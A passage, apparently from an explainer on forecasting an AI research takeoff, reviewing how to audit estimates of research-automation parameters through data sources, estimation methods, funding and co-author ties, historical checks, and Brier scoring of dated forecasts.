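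Whitfill and Wu took their one-third ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The categories may not match exactly. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ would not change, but if the ratio shifted over time, both estimates could be wrong. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the yearly totals.

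Methods need the same scrutiny. Erdil and colleagues warned that simply dividing the growth of software by the growth of research effort probably greatly overestimated r for computer chess. Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill (in their estimate from OpenAI's inputs) all use some version of that division.

None of this requires knowing who paid for the research, but funding and employment can suggest where to look first. METR gave Cunningham and colleagues financial and administrative support and employs their lead author, and the research centre Constellation hosted the work. Tadepalli works at GovAI and presented his paper at OpenAI and Forethought. Whitfill and Wu list only their universities, MIT and Yale. Josephson disclosed that he was an intern at Google DeepMind when he wrote his article. The overlap between the teams may matter more than any of these ties. Whitfill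 co-wrote three of the studies discussed here, and Davidson and Eth are among Chan's co-authors, so agreement among these studies counts for less. The same is true of the forecasts that share METR's study of Anthropic as a source.

Finally, an auditor can compare a model with past progress. Davidson points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so researchers could run fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This counts against the most pessimistic values of ρ, although individual companies may have kept running as many large experiments by spending more.

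Forecasts with dates are easier to test. In a METR pilot study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. Such forecasts are often scored by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the acceleration happens, the experts will score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85. If it doesn't, they will score 0.04 and 0.006. Showing which group is better at forecasting would take more than one question, perhaps a few dozen.

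Most takeoff models cannot be tested yet, because they predict only what would happen after full automation. Even then, testing them would take time. In the two cases at the start of this section, the second doubling takes 5.6 months if r is 1.2 and 6.7 months if r is 0.8. Measurement error could easily hide this difference of about one month, so modellers would need to publish their expected doubling times in advance and observers would need to track several doublings.
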